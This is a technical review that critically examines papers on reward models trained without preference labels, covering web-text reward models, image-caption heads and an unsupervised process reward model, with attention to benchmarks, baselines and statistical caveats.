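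## How the web-text reward models were compared with supervised ones

Fan and colleagues claim in their abstract that the web-text reward models "match or exceed strong supervised reward model baselines of similar size" in best-of-N selection and reinforcement learning. They are more cautious in the paper's conclusion, where they write "approach or match", and on the project page, where they acknowledge that the supervised models "remain stronger overall", especially on MATH.

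The supervised models in these experiments come from Skywork-Reward-V2, the family trained on 26 million curated preference pairs. They are a demanding baseline because the family's 8-billion-parameter Llama version ranks first, with a score of 84.1, in the RewardBench 2 ranking that Malik and colleagues published.

### Ranks within a size group

Fan and colleagues also compared their models with those on the public leaderboards of both RewardBench versions. They grouped the listed models by parameter count and added their own four. On RewardBench 2, where guessing scores about 25, their models ranked as follows.

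| Web-text reward model | Score | Rank in its group | A supervised model in the group | Its score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 33.2 | 3rd of 4 | Skywork-V2 Llama 1B | 64.4 |
| Llama 3B | 36.2 | 9th of 12 | Skywork-V2 Llama 3B | 74.7 |
| Qwen 3B | 46.2 | 8th of 12 | Skywork-V2 Qwen3 4B | 75.5 |
| Qwen 7B | 57.0 | 5th of 11 | Skywork-VL 7B | 68.8 |

The project page describes all four as top-ten models in their groups, but any model in a group of four is in the top ten. The scores are more informative. The web-text Llama 3B scores 11 points above chance, compared with 50 for the Skywork model of the same family and size.

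The ranks also depend on which models are in a group. Half of the models in the group for 3 to 4 billion parameters are smaller, with 0.6 to 2 billion. Including them does not make the web-text models look better, because four of the six beat both web-text models in the group. One of them, a Skywork model with 0.6 billion parameters, scored 61.3, higher than even the web-text Qwen 7B.

The 7B group, by contrast, leaves out every model with 8 billion parameters. Malik and colleagues and *Skywork-Reward-V2* together report scores above 57.0 for at least eight such models, so including them would move the web-text model from fifth place to thirteenth or lower. Yet Fan and colleagues use an 8B Skywork model as a baseline in their other experiments. Four of the six models ranked below the web-text model are versions of one older model, Beaver, and one of those versions scored 16.1, well below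 chance.

On the first RewardBench, the web-text Qwen 7B scored 73.8 and came 18th of 47. Nine of the 29 entries below it are the same reward model saved at different points in one training run, so the Qwen model's rank is a poor measure of how the method compares with supervised training.

### What the Qwen backbone contributed

The web-text Qwen 7B has by far the best RewardBench 2 score of the four, but it probably had most of that score before it was trained on web text. Fan and colleagues report that the largest average gain for any of their models was 7.7 points. If the Qwen 7B gained no more than that, it must have scored at least 49.3 with a random scoring head.

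A random head combines the backbone's features arbitrarily. It is as likely to favour bad answers as good ones, because reversing the sign of every weight produces an equally likely head that ranks all answers in the opposite order. A starting score near 50 therefore reflects a capable backbone and some luck with the head. Fan and colleagues report the spread over several random heads only for Llama 3B, so it is hard to say how much luck contributed here.

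Malik and colleagues trained the same backbone, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on more than 270,000 labelled pairs and reached 73.3, which is 16 points above the web-text model. The two training runs also differ in the amount and type of text, so labels may not account for the whole gap. Both scores are the best of several candidates, and Malik and colleagues chose theirs across settings and random seeds. Even so, this comparison is better evidence of the value of labels than any of the leaderboard ranks.

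### Best-of-N selection

In the selection experiments, Fan and colleagues compared the web-text Llama 3B and Qwen 7B with two baselines, the Skywork Llama 3B and 8B. Three Llama policies, with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, generated up to 32 answers to each prompt. The tasks were GSM8K, MATH-500, ToxiGen (deciding whether a statement is hateful) and IFEval (following precise instructions).

The Skywork models outperformed the web-text models in most settings. The web-text Qwen 7B was competitive on MATH-500 and ToxiGen, where it beat at least one of the two Skywork models in several cases. The web-text Llama 3B clearly improved results with the larger policies but improved them little or not at all with the smallest.

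The summary score for each reward model is its highest accuracy at any of six values of N, the number of answers it chooses from, ranging from 1 to 32. This tends to inflate every model's score. At N = 1 there is only one answer to choose, so the summary score can't fall below the policy's own accuracy, however badly the reward model chooses among 32 answers. Taking the maximum also tends to pick out lucky fluctuations. Sampling error on MATH-500's 500 problems is about four points either way at accuracies near 50%, so a small lead there is weak evidence that one reward model is better than another.

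ToxiGen is an odd test of best-of-N selection because the policy answers only "Yes" or "No". Thirty-two samples contain at most two different valid answers, and the reward model only has to score one word higher than the other. A good result here is little evidence that it can rank long solutions.

Fan and colleagues also found that the gap to Skywork narrowed as the policies became more capable. They take this as a good sign, but some narrowing would happen anyway. A reward model can affect the result only on problems where the policy produces both right and wrong answers. Suppose one reward model chooses correctly on 80% of those problems and another on 70%. If such problems make up 60% of the test, the two reward models' scores differ by 6 points. With a stronger policy that produces both right and wrong answers on only 20% of the test, the difference is 2 points, although neither reward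 model has changed.

On the two mathematics tasks, majority voting over the same answers would be a useful additional baseline.

### Reinforcement learning

The GRPO experiments are the most informative part of the paper because they include an untrained control. Fan and colleagues trained the 3B and 8B Llama policies on the MATH and GSM8K training problems. Each policy went through the problems five times, writing eight answers of up to 512 tokens to each problem. The reward came from the web-text Qwen 7B, from one of the two Skywork models, or, in the control, from the same Qwen model with its initial random head. The table gives accuracy on the test problems in per cent.

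| Source of the reward | 3B policy, MATH | 3B policy, GSM8K | 8B policy, MATH | 8B policy, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 26.8 | 78.9 | 42.3 | 87.6 |
| Untrained control, Qwen 7B | 39.9 | 81.2 | 42.8 | 87.9 |
| Web text, Qwen 7B | 42.0 | 82.3 | 43.7 | 88.6 |
| Skywork-V2 Llama 3B | 43.9 | 81.9 | 46.5 | 88.4 |
| Skywork-V2 Llama 8B | 41.9 | 83.3 | 44.7 | 88.2 |

The web-text model wins four of its eight comparisons with Skywork models, by 0.1 to 0.4 points, and loses the other four by 1.0 to 2.8 points. "Match" is a fair description of the GSM8K results, but on MATH with the 8B policy, the web-text model is behind both baselines.

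With the 3B policy on MATH, the web-text reward model raised accuracy by 15.2 points, but the control, a reward model that had learned nothing about rewards, raised it by 13.1 points, or 86% as much. This percentage was lower in the other settings.

| Setting | Gain with the control | Gain with the web-text model | Control's share of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B policy, MATH | 13.1 | 15.2 | 86% |
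| 3B policy, GSM8K | 2.3 | 3.4 | 68% |
| 8B policy, MATH | 0.5 | 1.4 | 36% |
| 8B policy, GSM8K | 0.3 | 1.0 | 30% |

Web-text training added 2.1 and 1.1 points over the control with the 3B policy but only 0.9 and 0.7 with the 8B policy, so the lower shares for the 8B policy do not mean that the training helped more there. On the GSM8K test set of 1,319 problems, 0.7 points is about nine problems.

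Training with a random head improved a policy's mathematics score by 13 points. Fan and colleagues say only that such a head can provide a useful reward in some settings. One possible explanation is the token limit. A solution that stops at 512 tokens without a final answer counts as wrong, and MATH solutions tend to be long. If the random head happened to score finished or shorter solutions higher, the policy could learn to finish within the limit, which would raise its accuracy without improving its reasoning. Counting unfinished answers before and after training would test this.

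The 86% also comes from a single random head. The control is the exact model from which the web-text training started, so it is the right choice for measuring what that training added. But a different random head might have rewarded worse answers and lowered the policy's accuracy. Repeating the experiment with several heads, each tested before and after training on web text, would show whether the training reliably improves the head or mostly refines one that happened to reward good answers already.

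The Skywork models use Llama backbones and have no such control, so nobody knows what an untrained Llama head would have achieved with these policies. The Qwen control can serve as a rough common reference. Relative to it, the Skywork 3B gained 4.0 points on MATH with the smaller policy, and the web-text model gained 2.1, about half as much. With the larger policy, the gains were 3.7 and 0.9, so the web-text model gained about a quarter as much.

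These experiments also do not separate good reward models from mediocre ones very well. The Skywork 3B produced a better policy than the Skywork 8B in three of the four settings, although the 8B scores almost ten points higher on RewardBench 2. Malik and colleagues found that, with PPO, reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 all produced similarly good policies, as long as the policy and the reward model had compatible origins. The web-text Qwen 7B scores 57.0, in the middle of that range, so it could produce nearly the same policy as a much better reward model.

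### Scores taken at their peak

For each accuracy after training in the GRPO table, Fan and colleagues reported the highest of five test-set accuracies, one for each pass through the training problems. They measured the policy before training only once. If training did nothing and accuracy fluctuated from pass to pass with a standard deviation of half a point, the highest of five measurements would still be about 0.6 points above the true accuracy, on average. The control's gain with the 8B policy is smaller than that, so its true gain may be zero. The comparison among reward models is less affected, because every result after training is the best of five, but this selection still favors policies whose accuracy fluctuates more.

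The RewardBench 2 gains are also peaks, apparently taken separately for each column. The test of the centering penalty shows how misleading this can be. The table compares the gains with and without the penalty, and its fourth column gives the average gain implied by the first three, assuming "other domains" is a plain average of the four remaining domains.

| Setting | Mathematics | Safety | Other domains | Average implied by the columns | Average reported |
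|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without centering | +16.9 | +5.9 | +8.6 | +9.5 | +6.4 |
| With centering | +16.1 | +5.4 | +7.4 | +8.5 | +7.7 |

The run without centering scores higher in every domain column but lower on the reported average, probably because its domains peaked at different points in training. If so, no single checkpoint had all three gains, and a user would get less improvement than the columns show. The gap between the domain scores and the reported average is only 0.8 points with centering, compared with 3.1 without it, so centering may help mainly by making the domains improve together.

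The usual remedy is to choose the saved model using separate validation data, then test that model once. For an unsupervised method, the validation data would also have to be unlabeled. Fan and colleagues could have used the loss on held-out web text to choose a model, or reported results for the final model.

### What else was unequal

Some of the differences between the web-text model and the Skywork models favour one side and some the other.

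The web-text model's backbone, a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, gives it an advantage on mathematics. With the same labelled data, Malik and colleagues got much better mathematics scores from this backbone than from a Llama 8B. Some of the test problems may also have been in Qwen2.5's pretraining data. The Skywork 3B has less than half as many parameters, so a tie with it does not show that the web-text model matches a supervised model of its own size.

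The choice of policies favours Skywork because both are Llama models, like the Skywork reward models. Malik and colleagues found that PPO worked worse when the reward model and the policy had different origins, and they tested only reward models that used the policy's tokenizer. Pairing a Qwen reward model with a Llama policy is a greater mismatch than any they tried, so the web-text model may have done well despite a disadvantage.

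Skywork had far more training data than the web-text models. The figures usually quoted, 11 million tokens for the web-text models and 26 million preference pairs for Skywork, understate the difference because they use different units. A pair averages about 730 tokens, including the prompt, in the ten preference datasets for which Fan and colleagues estimated labelling costs. If Skywork's pairs are similarly long, they contain about 19 billion tokens, more than a thousand times as much text. The web-text Qwen 7B was also trained with batches of 8 instead of 32, because larger batches brought little improvement on the instruction-tuned backbones. It therefore learned from only about 50,000 comparisons.

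The Skywork labels are also only partly human. According to *Skywork-Reward-V2*, annotators used search engines and language models to help verify a relatively small set of pairs. Over eight rounds, language models then labelled more pairs, using the verified ones as examples. Most of the 26 million pairs come from a later stage without human annotation, in which reward models and language models filtered or relabelled public data. The baseline represents the best available curation, so a shortfall against it does not measure the value of human labels.

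The results are better than the comparison with Skywork suggests. Training on a few thousand pieces of unlabeled web text turned a random head into a reward model that beat its own starting point in all four GRPO settings. If the training had no effect, four wins out of four would happen by chance about one time in 16. The evidence is weaker than that because the four settings share one reward model and so are not independent. Fan and colleagues see the method as a way to reduce the cost of human feedback, not as a replacement for it.

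### A baseline that would isolate the labels

The experiment with labelled preferences nearly provides a matched baseline. At face value, web text did better than labels, raising the plain Llama 3B's RewardBench 2 average by 7.7 points compared with 6.5 for labels.

The two figures are not comparable, though, because 7.7 is the peak gain and 6.5 is the gain at the end of training. The labelled run also used different software, twice the learning rate and batches of 512 pairs. More importantly, it is a poorly tuned example of supervised training, which makes it as misleading a baseline as a model trained on 26 million pairs. A gain of 6.5 points leaves the model at about 35, if it started from the same head, while Malik and colleagues reached 64.9 with labels on a plain Llama 8B. The larger backbone probably explains only part of that difference.

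A better experiment would use one backbone, one loss and the same set of random heads for three reward models:

1. The first learns to recognise continuations of web text, as now.
2. The second does the same with prompts and answers from a preference dataset. It learns to score an answer to the given prompt above answers to other prompts, and never sees which answers people preferred.
3. The third uses the same prompts and answers with their preference labels.

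Comparing the first two models would show the effect of the text, and comparing the last two would show the effect of the labels. All three should be given the same number of comparisons and tuned with equal effort. Training the third model on 1,000, 10,000 and 50,000 labelled pairs would also show how many labelled pairs it needs to perform as well as the web-text model. That number is more useful to a developer than whether the web-text method "matches" a particular model.

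Such an experiment would be cheap. By the paper's own estimates, having GPT-4o write and judge 50,000 pairs would cost about $335.

*IsoVRBench* (2026) makes a comparison closer to this, using two reward models for generated video. One learned from automatically constructed preference labels. The baseline, VideoReward, has the same backbone, size and architecture but learned from human preferences. The model trained without human labels scored higher on one benchmark, 60.1 to 56.3, and lower on three, by 1.7, 2.0 and 5.2 points. Even these results should be read with caution, because knowing which two generators made the clips is enough to predict 74 to 78% of the labels in video preference benchmarks. A reward model trained on human preferences can therefore score well by recognising the generators.

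Nobody outside the team seems to have published a replication of the web-text results. In spring 2026 the team's Hugging Face page had the two training sets but none of the trained reward models, so an outsider would have to retrain them to check the scores. Li and colleagues, from the same team, have since compared equal numbers of label-free and curated training pairs, but only with images.

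## A reward model for images and text without preference labels

Li and colleagues applied the web-text idea to models that read images. Most of their rejected answers are damaged copies of the true answer, whereas Fan and colleagues had used continuations from other pages.

The backbone is Qwen3-VL, a family of instruction-tuned models that read images and text, in sizes from 2 to 32 billion parameters. Li and colleagues leave all of its weights unchanged and train only a linear head, which has 2,048 weights on the smallest backbone. To score an answer, they run the image, prompt and answer through the backbone once, average the internal representations of the answer's tokens at one chosen layer, and multiply the result by the head's weights:

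score = w · (average over the answer's tokens of h_t)

Here h_t is the representation of token t, and w is the list of weights. Training uses batches of eight pairs and compares each true caption with all eight damaged ones. The loss is Bradley-Terry, applied to 0.1 times the difference in scores.

### Captions with a fact changed

Changing "red" to "blue" in a caption that mentions "two brown horses beside a red fence" keeps the subject, length and style the same, so the head can only learn from the changed fact. Half of the 15,000 pairs in the smaller training set have a single edit of this kind, to a colour, number, size or spatial word. Another 15% have all such words changed. In the rest, the altered caption takes its ending from another caption (17%), has its sentences reordered and about 30% of them removed (10%), or is replaced by a caption from a different image (8%).

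These edits address the weakness of unrelated negatives, which can teach even a perfect model about topics but nothing about quality. Li and colleagues give a simplified example in which a share η of the original captions is correct, and editing makes correct captions incorrect and incorrect ones correct. The ideal model then scores a correct caption higher than an incorrect one by log(η / (1 − η)), which is 2.2 if 90% of the originals are correct. In practice, changing a wrong colour usually gives another wrong colour, so mistakes in the originals should do less harm than the example implies.

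A program makes the edits without a language model and produces 22,000 pairs in ten seconds on one processor core. The original captions took much more work. Only the images come from the web, although Li and colleagues call the text "web captions". For *Molmo and PixMo*, Deitke, Clark and colleagues (2024) had annotators describe each image aloud for at least a minute, then used a language model to turn the transcripts into captions averaging 196 words. Nobody compared two answers, so these are not preference labels, but the method still depends on careful human descriptions.

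Li and colleagues also tried training a head with human captions as the chosen answers and model-written captions as the rejected ones. It scored 36% on a benchmark where guessing gives 50%. It had probably learned to recognise human writing, which doesn't help when models wrote both answers.

### Choosing the layer with labelled data

Li and colleagues looked for the best layer by training a head on each one and comparing the heads on *Multimodal RewardBench* (Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad, 2025), a set of 5,211 expert-annotated pairs of answers. The best layer was four below the top for the 2B backbone, six for the 4B, and twelve for the 8B and 32B. The comparison covers five of the benchmark's categories and leaves out visual question answering and the safety category, where scores mostly reflect answer length.

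The reported gain of 5.8 points comes from the 4B backbone, where accuracy in the five categories was 63.3% at the chosen layer and 57.5% at the last. The layer was chosen using this same benchmark, so the figure may be somewhat inflated. Across all the benchmark's categories, the gain was 2.8 points. On VL-RewardBench, which was not used in the design, it was 2.1 points. With GLM-4.1V-9B, a backbone from another family, the gain was 6.4 points on the first benchmark but only 0.4 on VL-RewardBench.

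The labels have limited influence. They only select one of a few dozen layers and never change the head's weights, and several neighbouring layers do about equally well. Li and colleagues also kept their original mix of edits even though single-word edits alone scored about three points higher on VL-RewardBench, which supports their statement that they did not tune on that test.

Still, someone without labels could not choose the layer this way, and no fixed rule would work instead, because the best depth ranges from about a seventh to a third of the way down. *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models* (2021) recommends that the number of examples a method needs include those used to select the model. By that standard, this method uses up to 4,711 labelled pairs, the number publicly released. Far fewer might be enough, since if two heads disagreed on a fifth of the pairs, a gap of 5.8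 points between them would equal two standard errors with about 230 labels.

"Unsupervised" therefore describes how the head is trained, but not the whole procedure. Li and colleagues disclose this in their abstract, and "trained without preference labels, with the layer chosen on labelled pairs" would be more accurate than the title.

### GPT-4o as the baseline

GPT-4o is a general-purpose model that the benchmarks' makers prompted to compare answers. OpenAI has not disclosed its size, and the model does not share a backbone or training data with the 32B head. Beating GPT-4o shows that the head is useful, but it is weak evidence about the value of preference labels.

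Other papers provide more informative comparisons. In *You Only Judge Once*, Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested the head's own backbone as a prompted judge and trained a 4B version of Qwen3-VL on labelled preferences. *Skywork-VL Reward* (2025) describes a supervised 7B reward model. The table gives accuracy in per cent. The macro average gives the three parts of VL-RewardBench equal weight.

| Model | VL-RewardBench, overall | VL-RewardBench, macro average | Multimodal RewardBench | Multimodal RewardBench 2 |
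|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32B head, no preference labels | 72.4 | 64.9 | 73.3 | 59.9 |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 65.8 | 62.4 | 72.8 | 59.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B, prompted | – | 67.1 | 79.0 | 64.6 |
| 4B head, no preference labels | 68.0 | 60.0 | 72.4 | – |
| Qwen3-VL-4B, trained on labels | – | 67.4 | 73.5 | – |
| Skywork-VL Reward, 7B | 73.1 | 69.0 | 74.2 | – |

The 32B head is level with GPT-4o on two benchmarks and 6.6 points ahead on VL-RewardBench. That lead comes entirely from pairs that test for hallucination (descriptions of things that are not in the image), where the head scores 81.0% and GPT-4o 67.6%. GPT-4o is ahead on general questions (49.1% to 47.5%) and reasoning (70.5% to 66.3%). Because hallucination pairs make up 60% of the test, Li, Wei and colleagues (2024) recommend the macro average in *VL-RewardBench*, which weights the three categories equally and reduces the head's lead to 2.5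 points.

The hallucination pairs also resemble the head's training data. In POVID, one of their source datasets, the rejected answers are correct image descriptions with errors inserted. GPT-4o may have its own advantage on the reasoning pairs, because it drafted their labels before people checked them.

GPT-4o was also an old model to compare against by October 2026. *Multimodal RewardBench 2* (Hu, Askari-Hemmat and colleagues, 2025) had already called it "no longer suitable" for evaluating frontier models that handle images. Gemini 3 Pro scored 76.3% on that benchmark.

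Qwen3-VL-32B, the head's own backbone, beats the head by 2.2 to 5.7 points on all three benchmarks when prompted as a judge. Li and colleagues ran this comparison only on Multimodal RewardBench 2, where they report that the head trails by 4.7 points. The head uses less compute, since it needs one pass per answer and generates no text. But a developer with enough compute for written judgments gets better results from the same model without training anything.

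Li and colleagues did not test any published supervised reward model. The closest match for size and backbone is the labelled 4B model, which leads the 4B head by 7.4 points on the macro average and 1.1 on Multimodal RewardBench. Yang, Ma and colleagues trained it on 436,000 preference samples and trained more than a linear head, so the gap does not measure the effect of labels alone. Skywork-VL Reward beats even the 32B head on both benchmarks with less than a quarter of the parameters. The 7B model in *Learning What Matters* (2026) also beats the 32B head on VL-RewardBench, scoring 73.1% overall and 71.8% on the macro average.

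### The same number of labelled pairs

Li and colleagues trained supervised models for comparison. They used RLAIF-V, a dataset in which AI feedback determined the better answer, and gave each method 15,000 pairs and the same 2B backbone. RLAIF-V contains 326 of the 1,247 pairs in VL-RewardBench, so the table uses only the other 921.

| Training data | What training changes | Multimodal RewardBench, five categories | VL-RewardBench, without overlap |
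|---|---|---|---|
| Captions with one word changed | Linear head | 57.4 | 74.7 |
| RLAIF-V labels | Linear head | 54.4 | 67.2 |
| RLAIF-V labels | Language model as well | 61.3 | 72.7 |

When only a linear head is trained, edited captions give better results than preference labels. However, the head trained on RLAIF-V's labels reached only 55% accuracy on held-out pairs from that dataset, so it had learned very little from them. When the language model is trained too, labels score 3.9 points higher than captions on the first benchmark and 2.0 points lower on the second, though the second difference is within sampling error. The captions are also longer, so the head trained on them had more than twice as many tokens to learn from. A simple head apparently learns more easily from edited captions, but the experiment does not show that they contain more information about quality than labels do.

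The claim that training takes about a thousandth of the compute of fine-tuning also needs qualifying, because it excludes running the backbone over the training pairs, which both methods require. As a rule of thumb, a training step takes about three times as much compute as a forward pass, so the total saving for a single pass through the data would be closer to threefold. The saving grows with further passes because the head can reuse the stored representations.

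### Two heads with the same score

To test what a benchmark score leaves out, Li and colleagues sorted the edited captions with CLIP, an older model that measures how well a text fits an image. They trained one 2B head on edits that clearly lowered CLIP's score and another on edits that hardly changed it. The two sets were the top and bottom quarters of the data, not halves as the abstract says.

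The two heads scored 59.7% and 60.3% on the five categories of Multimodal RewardBench, so a developer choosing by that benchmark would have had no reason to prefer either. The second head scored higher on the hallucination pairs of VL-RewardBench, 78.4% to 72.0%, a gap of nearly three standard errors. The first head scored higher on reasoning, 63.4% to 56.8%.

The two heads may differ because of where the edits occurred rather than what they changed. CLIP reads only the first 77 tokens of a text, and in 43% of the pairs the edit comes after that. The quarter of pairs with little change in score are all among these. With the 4B backbone, the gap on hallucination was smaller, at 4.4 points, and the scores on the first benchmark were 1.6 points apart.

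### Choosing among 16 answers

Li and colleagues next used the heads to select the best of 16 answers from Qwen3-VL policies with 2 and 8 billion parameters. On MathVista and MMMU, two existing sets of questions about images, majority voting beat the heads by 1.4 to 3.8 points. The heads did better on 500 hard questions that Claude had written about photographs. The table gives the accuracy of the selected answers in per cent.

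| Method of selection | 2B policy | 8B policy |
|---|---|---|
| Policy's single most likely answer | 68.4 | 64.8 |
| Majority vote | 73.6 | 66.8 |
| Log-likelihood from the 2B backbone, no reward training | 71.4 | 76.0 |
| 2B head | 74.2 | 77.6 |
| 8B head | 76.2 | 74.0 |
| Perfect selection | 94.0 | 88.4 |

The log-likelihood method favours the answer to which the untrained backbone assigns the highest probability. With the 8B policy, this method beats majority voting by 9.2 points, and the 2B head beats majority voting by 10.8. The difference between the two is within sampling error, so training the head added little that the experiment could detect. The 8B policy often repeated the same wrong answer, so using almost any other model to judge its answers helped.

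The 8B head scores higher than the 2B head on the five categories and on VL-RewardBench, but it selects worse answers from the 8B policy and better ones from the 2B policy. Li, Wei and colleagues found a correlation above 0.9 between VL-RewardBench accuracy and best-of-8 gains, but they compared six prompted judges of very different ability, up to GPT-4o. Both results can hold, because a benchmark can separate strong judges from weak ones and still fail to rank a few similar heads. The new result is a reason for caution about small differences in benchmark scores, but it covers too few heads to estimate a correlation.

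The heads did not improve captions. Li and colleagues measured the share of captions that mentioned an object absent from the image. Across four tests, this share was 35 to 40% for the policies' most likely captions and 38 to 41% for captions selected by the 8B head. Perfect selection would have brought it down to 6 to 9%. Yet every scorer ranked a caption above a copy with one planted error at least 93% of the time. Spotting a planted error is apparently much easier than finding the most truthful of 16 different captions.

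### Training on the policy's own errors

That failure suggested training the head on the mistakes that the policy really makes. The bootstrap works as follows:

1. The policy writes 16 answers to each prompt.
2. An automatic verifier marks them. For questions, it compares the answer with the known one. For captions, it checks the objects mentioned against the objects recorded for the image.
3. The researchers pair correct answers with wrong ones to the same prompt.
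4. They train the head on these pairs and use it to select answers again.

The new head lowered the share of captions that mention absent objects by 5.1 points compared with the policies' most likely captions. Some of its 3,462 training pairs came from the caption sets used for testing, so a fairer figure is 4.1 points, from a run that trained on no pairs from the set being tested. The same verifier supplied the training labels and measured the result, and a caption can avoid absent objects by mentioning fewer things. Even the 5.1-point gain is only about a sixth of what perfect selection would achieve.

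While the head became better at choosing among these policies' responses, it became worse at judging the pairs in VL-RewardBench, which other models had written. Its score on the benchmark fell from 67.9% to 61.5%, and its accuracy on hallucination pairs fell from 76.9% to 68.8%.

The bootstrap needs no new annotators, but it is not unsupervised, because about 70% of its pairs depend on questions with known answers and the caption checks depend on existing records of what each image contains.

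The same procedure helped select generated images, with an object detector as the verifier. On 160 difficult prompts, randomly selected images passed the detector's checks 76.5% of the time. Selecting with an 8B head trained on verified pairs raised this rate by 5.4 points (95% confidence interval 0.5 to 10.3), and selecting with CLIP raised it by 3.0 points without any new training. Selecting with a 2B head trained only on edited captions lowered it by 6.5 points.

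Li and colleagues also trained the 2B policy on pairs of its own answers. The share of captions that mentioned objects not in the image fell from 44.6% to 39.0% when the 8B head chose the pairs, and to 41.4% when the verifier did. It fell to 41.2% with random pairs, so most of the improvement did not depend on knowing which answer was better.

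## Scoring the steps of a solution without labelled errors

Reward models trained on decoys, coherent labels, web text or edited captions give one score to a whole answer. A process reward model has to find the step where a solution goes wrong, and labels for that task are especially expensive. Gadetsky and colleagues trained one, uPRM, without step labels or known final answers. It learns from the probabilities that an ordinary language model gives to a plus or a minus sign after each step.

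### A plus or a minus after each step

The language model is Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. Its written instructions tell it to act as a strict judge of mathematics and to answer each step with "+" if it is correct and "−" if it is not. The researchers never ask for its verdict, though. They write the marks into the text themselves and record how probable the model found each one. To test whether the first error is in step j, they put a plus after every earlier step and a minus after step j:

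S(j) = log p⁺₁ + log p⁺₂ + … + log p⁺ⱼ₋₁ + log p⁻ⱼ

Here p⁺ₜ and p⁻ₜ are the probabilities of a plus and a minus after step t, rescaled to add up to one. For a solution with no error, every step gets a plus, and the score is the sum of log p⁺ₜ over all steps.

Suppose a solution to 3x + 4 = 19 has three steps: "3x = 15", "x = 6" and "the answer is 6". The division in the second step is wrong, but the third step follows from its result. Assume that the model's probability of a plus is 0.9 after step one, 0.3 after step two and 0.6 after step three.

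| Place of the first error | Marks | Product of the probabilities | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | − | 0.1 | −2.30 |
| Step 2 | + − | 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63 | −0.46 |
| Step 3 | + + − | 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.11 | −2.23 |
| No error | + + + | 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.16 | −1.82 |

Step 2 has the highest score. The four products add up to one, so they form a probability distribution over the possible places. Choosing the highest-scoring place for each solution needs no training, and Gadetsky and colleagues use this prompted judge as a baseline.

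### Scoring solutions together

uPRM's training signal comes from scoring about 13 solutions in one long text. Each solution appears with its candidate marks, so the marks on earlier solutions serve as examples for later ones. The joint score is the average of the individual scores, each computed with the earlier solutions in view.

Suppose the solution above comes first. If its marks put the error in step 2, a second solution scores −0.9, and the joint score is (−0.46 − 0.9) / 2 = −0.68. If its marks show no error, the language model has a misleading example, and the second solution might score only −1.3, for a joint score of −1.56. Accurate marks therefore raise the joint score in two ways, because they are probable themselves and they make accurate marks on later solutions more probable.

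ICM relies on a similar effect, but it predicts each label from all the others. uPRM's score is based on predicting each mark only from what comes before it, which makes the score closer to the joint probability that Qiu and colleagues analysed.

### Two answers that score too well

In early experiments, the researchers noticed that joint scoring can give a very high score to labels that merely repeat a pattern across solutions. If every solution so far has a minus after its first step, the language model predicts that the next one will too, whether or not that step is correct. The same happens if every solution has only pluses.

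The correction is a penalty that applies when too many solutions get one of these two extreme labels. A solution with T steps has the weight

W = 1 + log √(T + 1)

so extreme labels on longer solutions, which have more possible places for an error, count for more. The penalty is zero until the solutions with extreme labels make up more than 75% of the total weight. Beyond that point, it equals the excess, divided by the number of solutions.

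With 13 solutions of six steps each, every weight is 1.97 and the limit is 19.2. Nine extreme labels add up to 17.8, which is under the limit, so they incur no penalty. Ten incur a penalty of 0.04, and thirteen incur 0.49. The penalty discourages total collapse but has little other effect. Gadetsky and colleagues tried other limits and found no significant difference.

However, the correction assumes that the share of solutions without a mistake stays within the limit. If a strong policy solved 95% of a set of easy problems without a mistake, the true labels would exceed the limit, and the penalty would push the reward model to mark errors that aren't there. A developer would then have to raise the limit, which requires a rough idea of how often the policy is right.

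As a second safeguard, the training objective rewards uncertainty by adding γ times the entropy of the reward model's predictions. Entropy is high when the probability is spread over many places and zero when it is all on one. If the solutions were scored one at a time, the best predictions would be proportional to exp(S(j)/γ). With γ set to 1, they would match the judge's own probabilities, with 63% on step 2 in the example, and with γ set to 3 they would be flatter, with 37% on step 2.

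Scoring solutions together makes the predictions much more confident than this. The entropy fell almost to zero within 400 training steps with γ at 1, while the predictions stayed nearly uniform with γ at 9. Gadetsky and colleagues chose 3, where the entropy fell gradually. They based this choice on the training curves, so it needed no labelled data, unlike the choice of layer for the image reward model.

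### Training the reward model

uPRM has the same Qwen backbone as the judge, with small trainable adapters added to its layers. A two-layer network replaces the usual output layer and gives the probability that each step is correct. Each round of training works like this:

1. The researchers pack unlabelled solutions together in random order until they contain 80 steps.
2. The reward model reads each solution separately and gives a probability to every possible place of the first error.
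3. The training program draws one place for each solution according to these probabilities.
4. The original language model, without the adapters, reads all the solutions with the corresponding marks and computes the joint score.
5. Reinforcement learning makes the drawn places more likely if they led to a higher score than expected, and less likely if they led to a lower one.

The method needs reinforcement learning because the error locations are separate choices, and each choice changes the context for later solutions. A small extra network estimates how well those later solutions will score, which makes the feedback less noisy. After training, uPRM scores each solution alone and needs no examples, so running it takes no more compute than running any other process reward model of its size.

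The training solutions come from PRM800K, a public dataset in which people judged every step of model-written solutions to MATH problems. uPRM never sees those judgments, but they may have shaped the solutions. Zheng and colleagues point out that the complete solutions in one part of the PRM800K test set all stop at their first wrong step. If many of the training solutions do too, no steps follow the error, so the reward model cannot place it too late. That would make the task easier, although the model would still have to judge whether the last step is wrong. Training on freshly generated solutions would show how much this matters.

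### The supervised version

For a controlled comparison, Gadetsky and colleagues trained sPRM, a supervised model with the same 14-billion-parameter backbone, architecture and PRM800K solutions as the unsupervised model. sPRM is trained on the human step labels with ordinary supervised training, which raises the probability it assigns to the labelled position of the first error. The two models differ in both labels and training method, so a gap between them could come from either.

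The other supervised models in the comparison have 7 or 8 billion parameters. uPRM is about twice as large, which should help it, but several of the others start from versions of Qwen that specialise in mathematics.

### Finding the first error

ProcessBench is the most direct test because it measures how well the model does the task it learned. The table lists F1 scores for uPRM and the prompted judge, along with others published elsewhere.

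| Model | Step labels from | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted judge, 14B | None | 49.8 | 42.8 | 29.4 | 26.6 | 37.2 |
| uPRM, 14B | None | 58.3 | 52.6 | 42.7 | 39.8 | 48.4 |
| Same 14B backbone, writing a critique | None | 63.3 | 55.2 | 44.0 | 39.4 | 50.5 |
| Math-Shepherd, 7B | Known final answers | 47.9 | 29.5 | 24.8 | 23.8 | 31.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K | People | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 | 56.5 |
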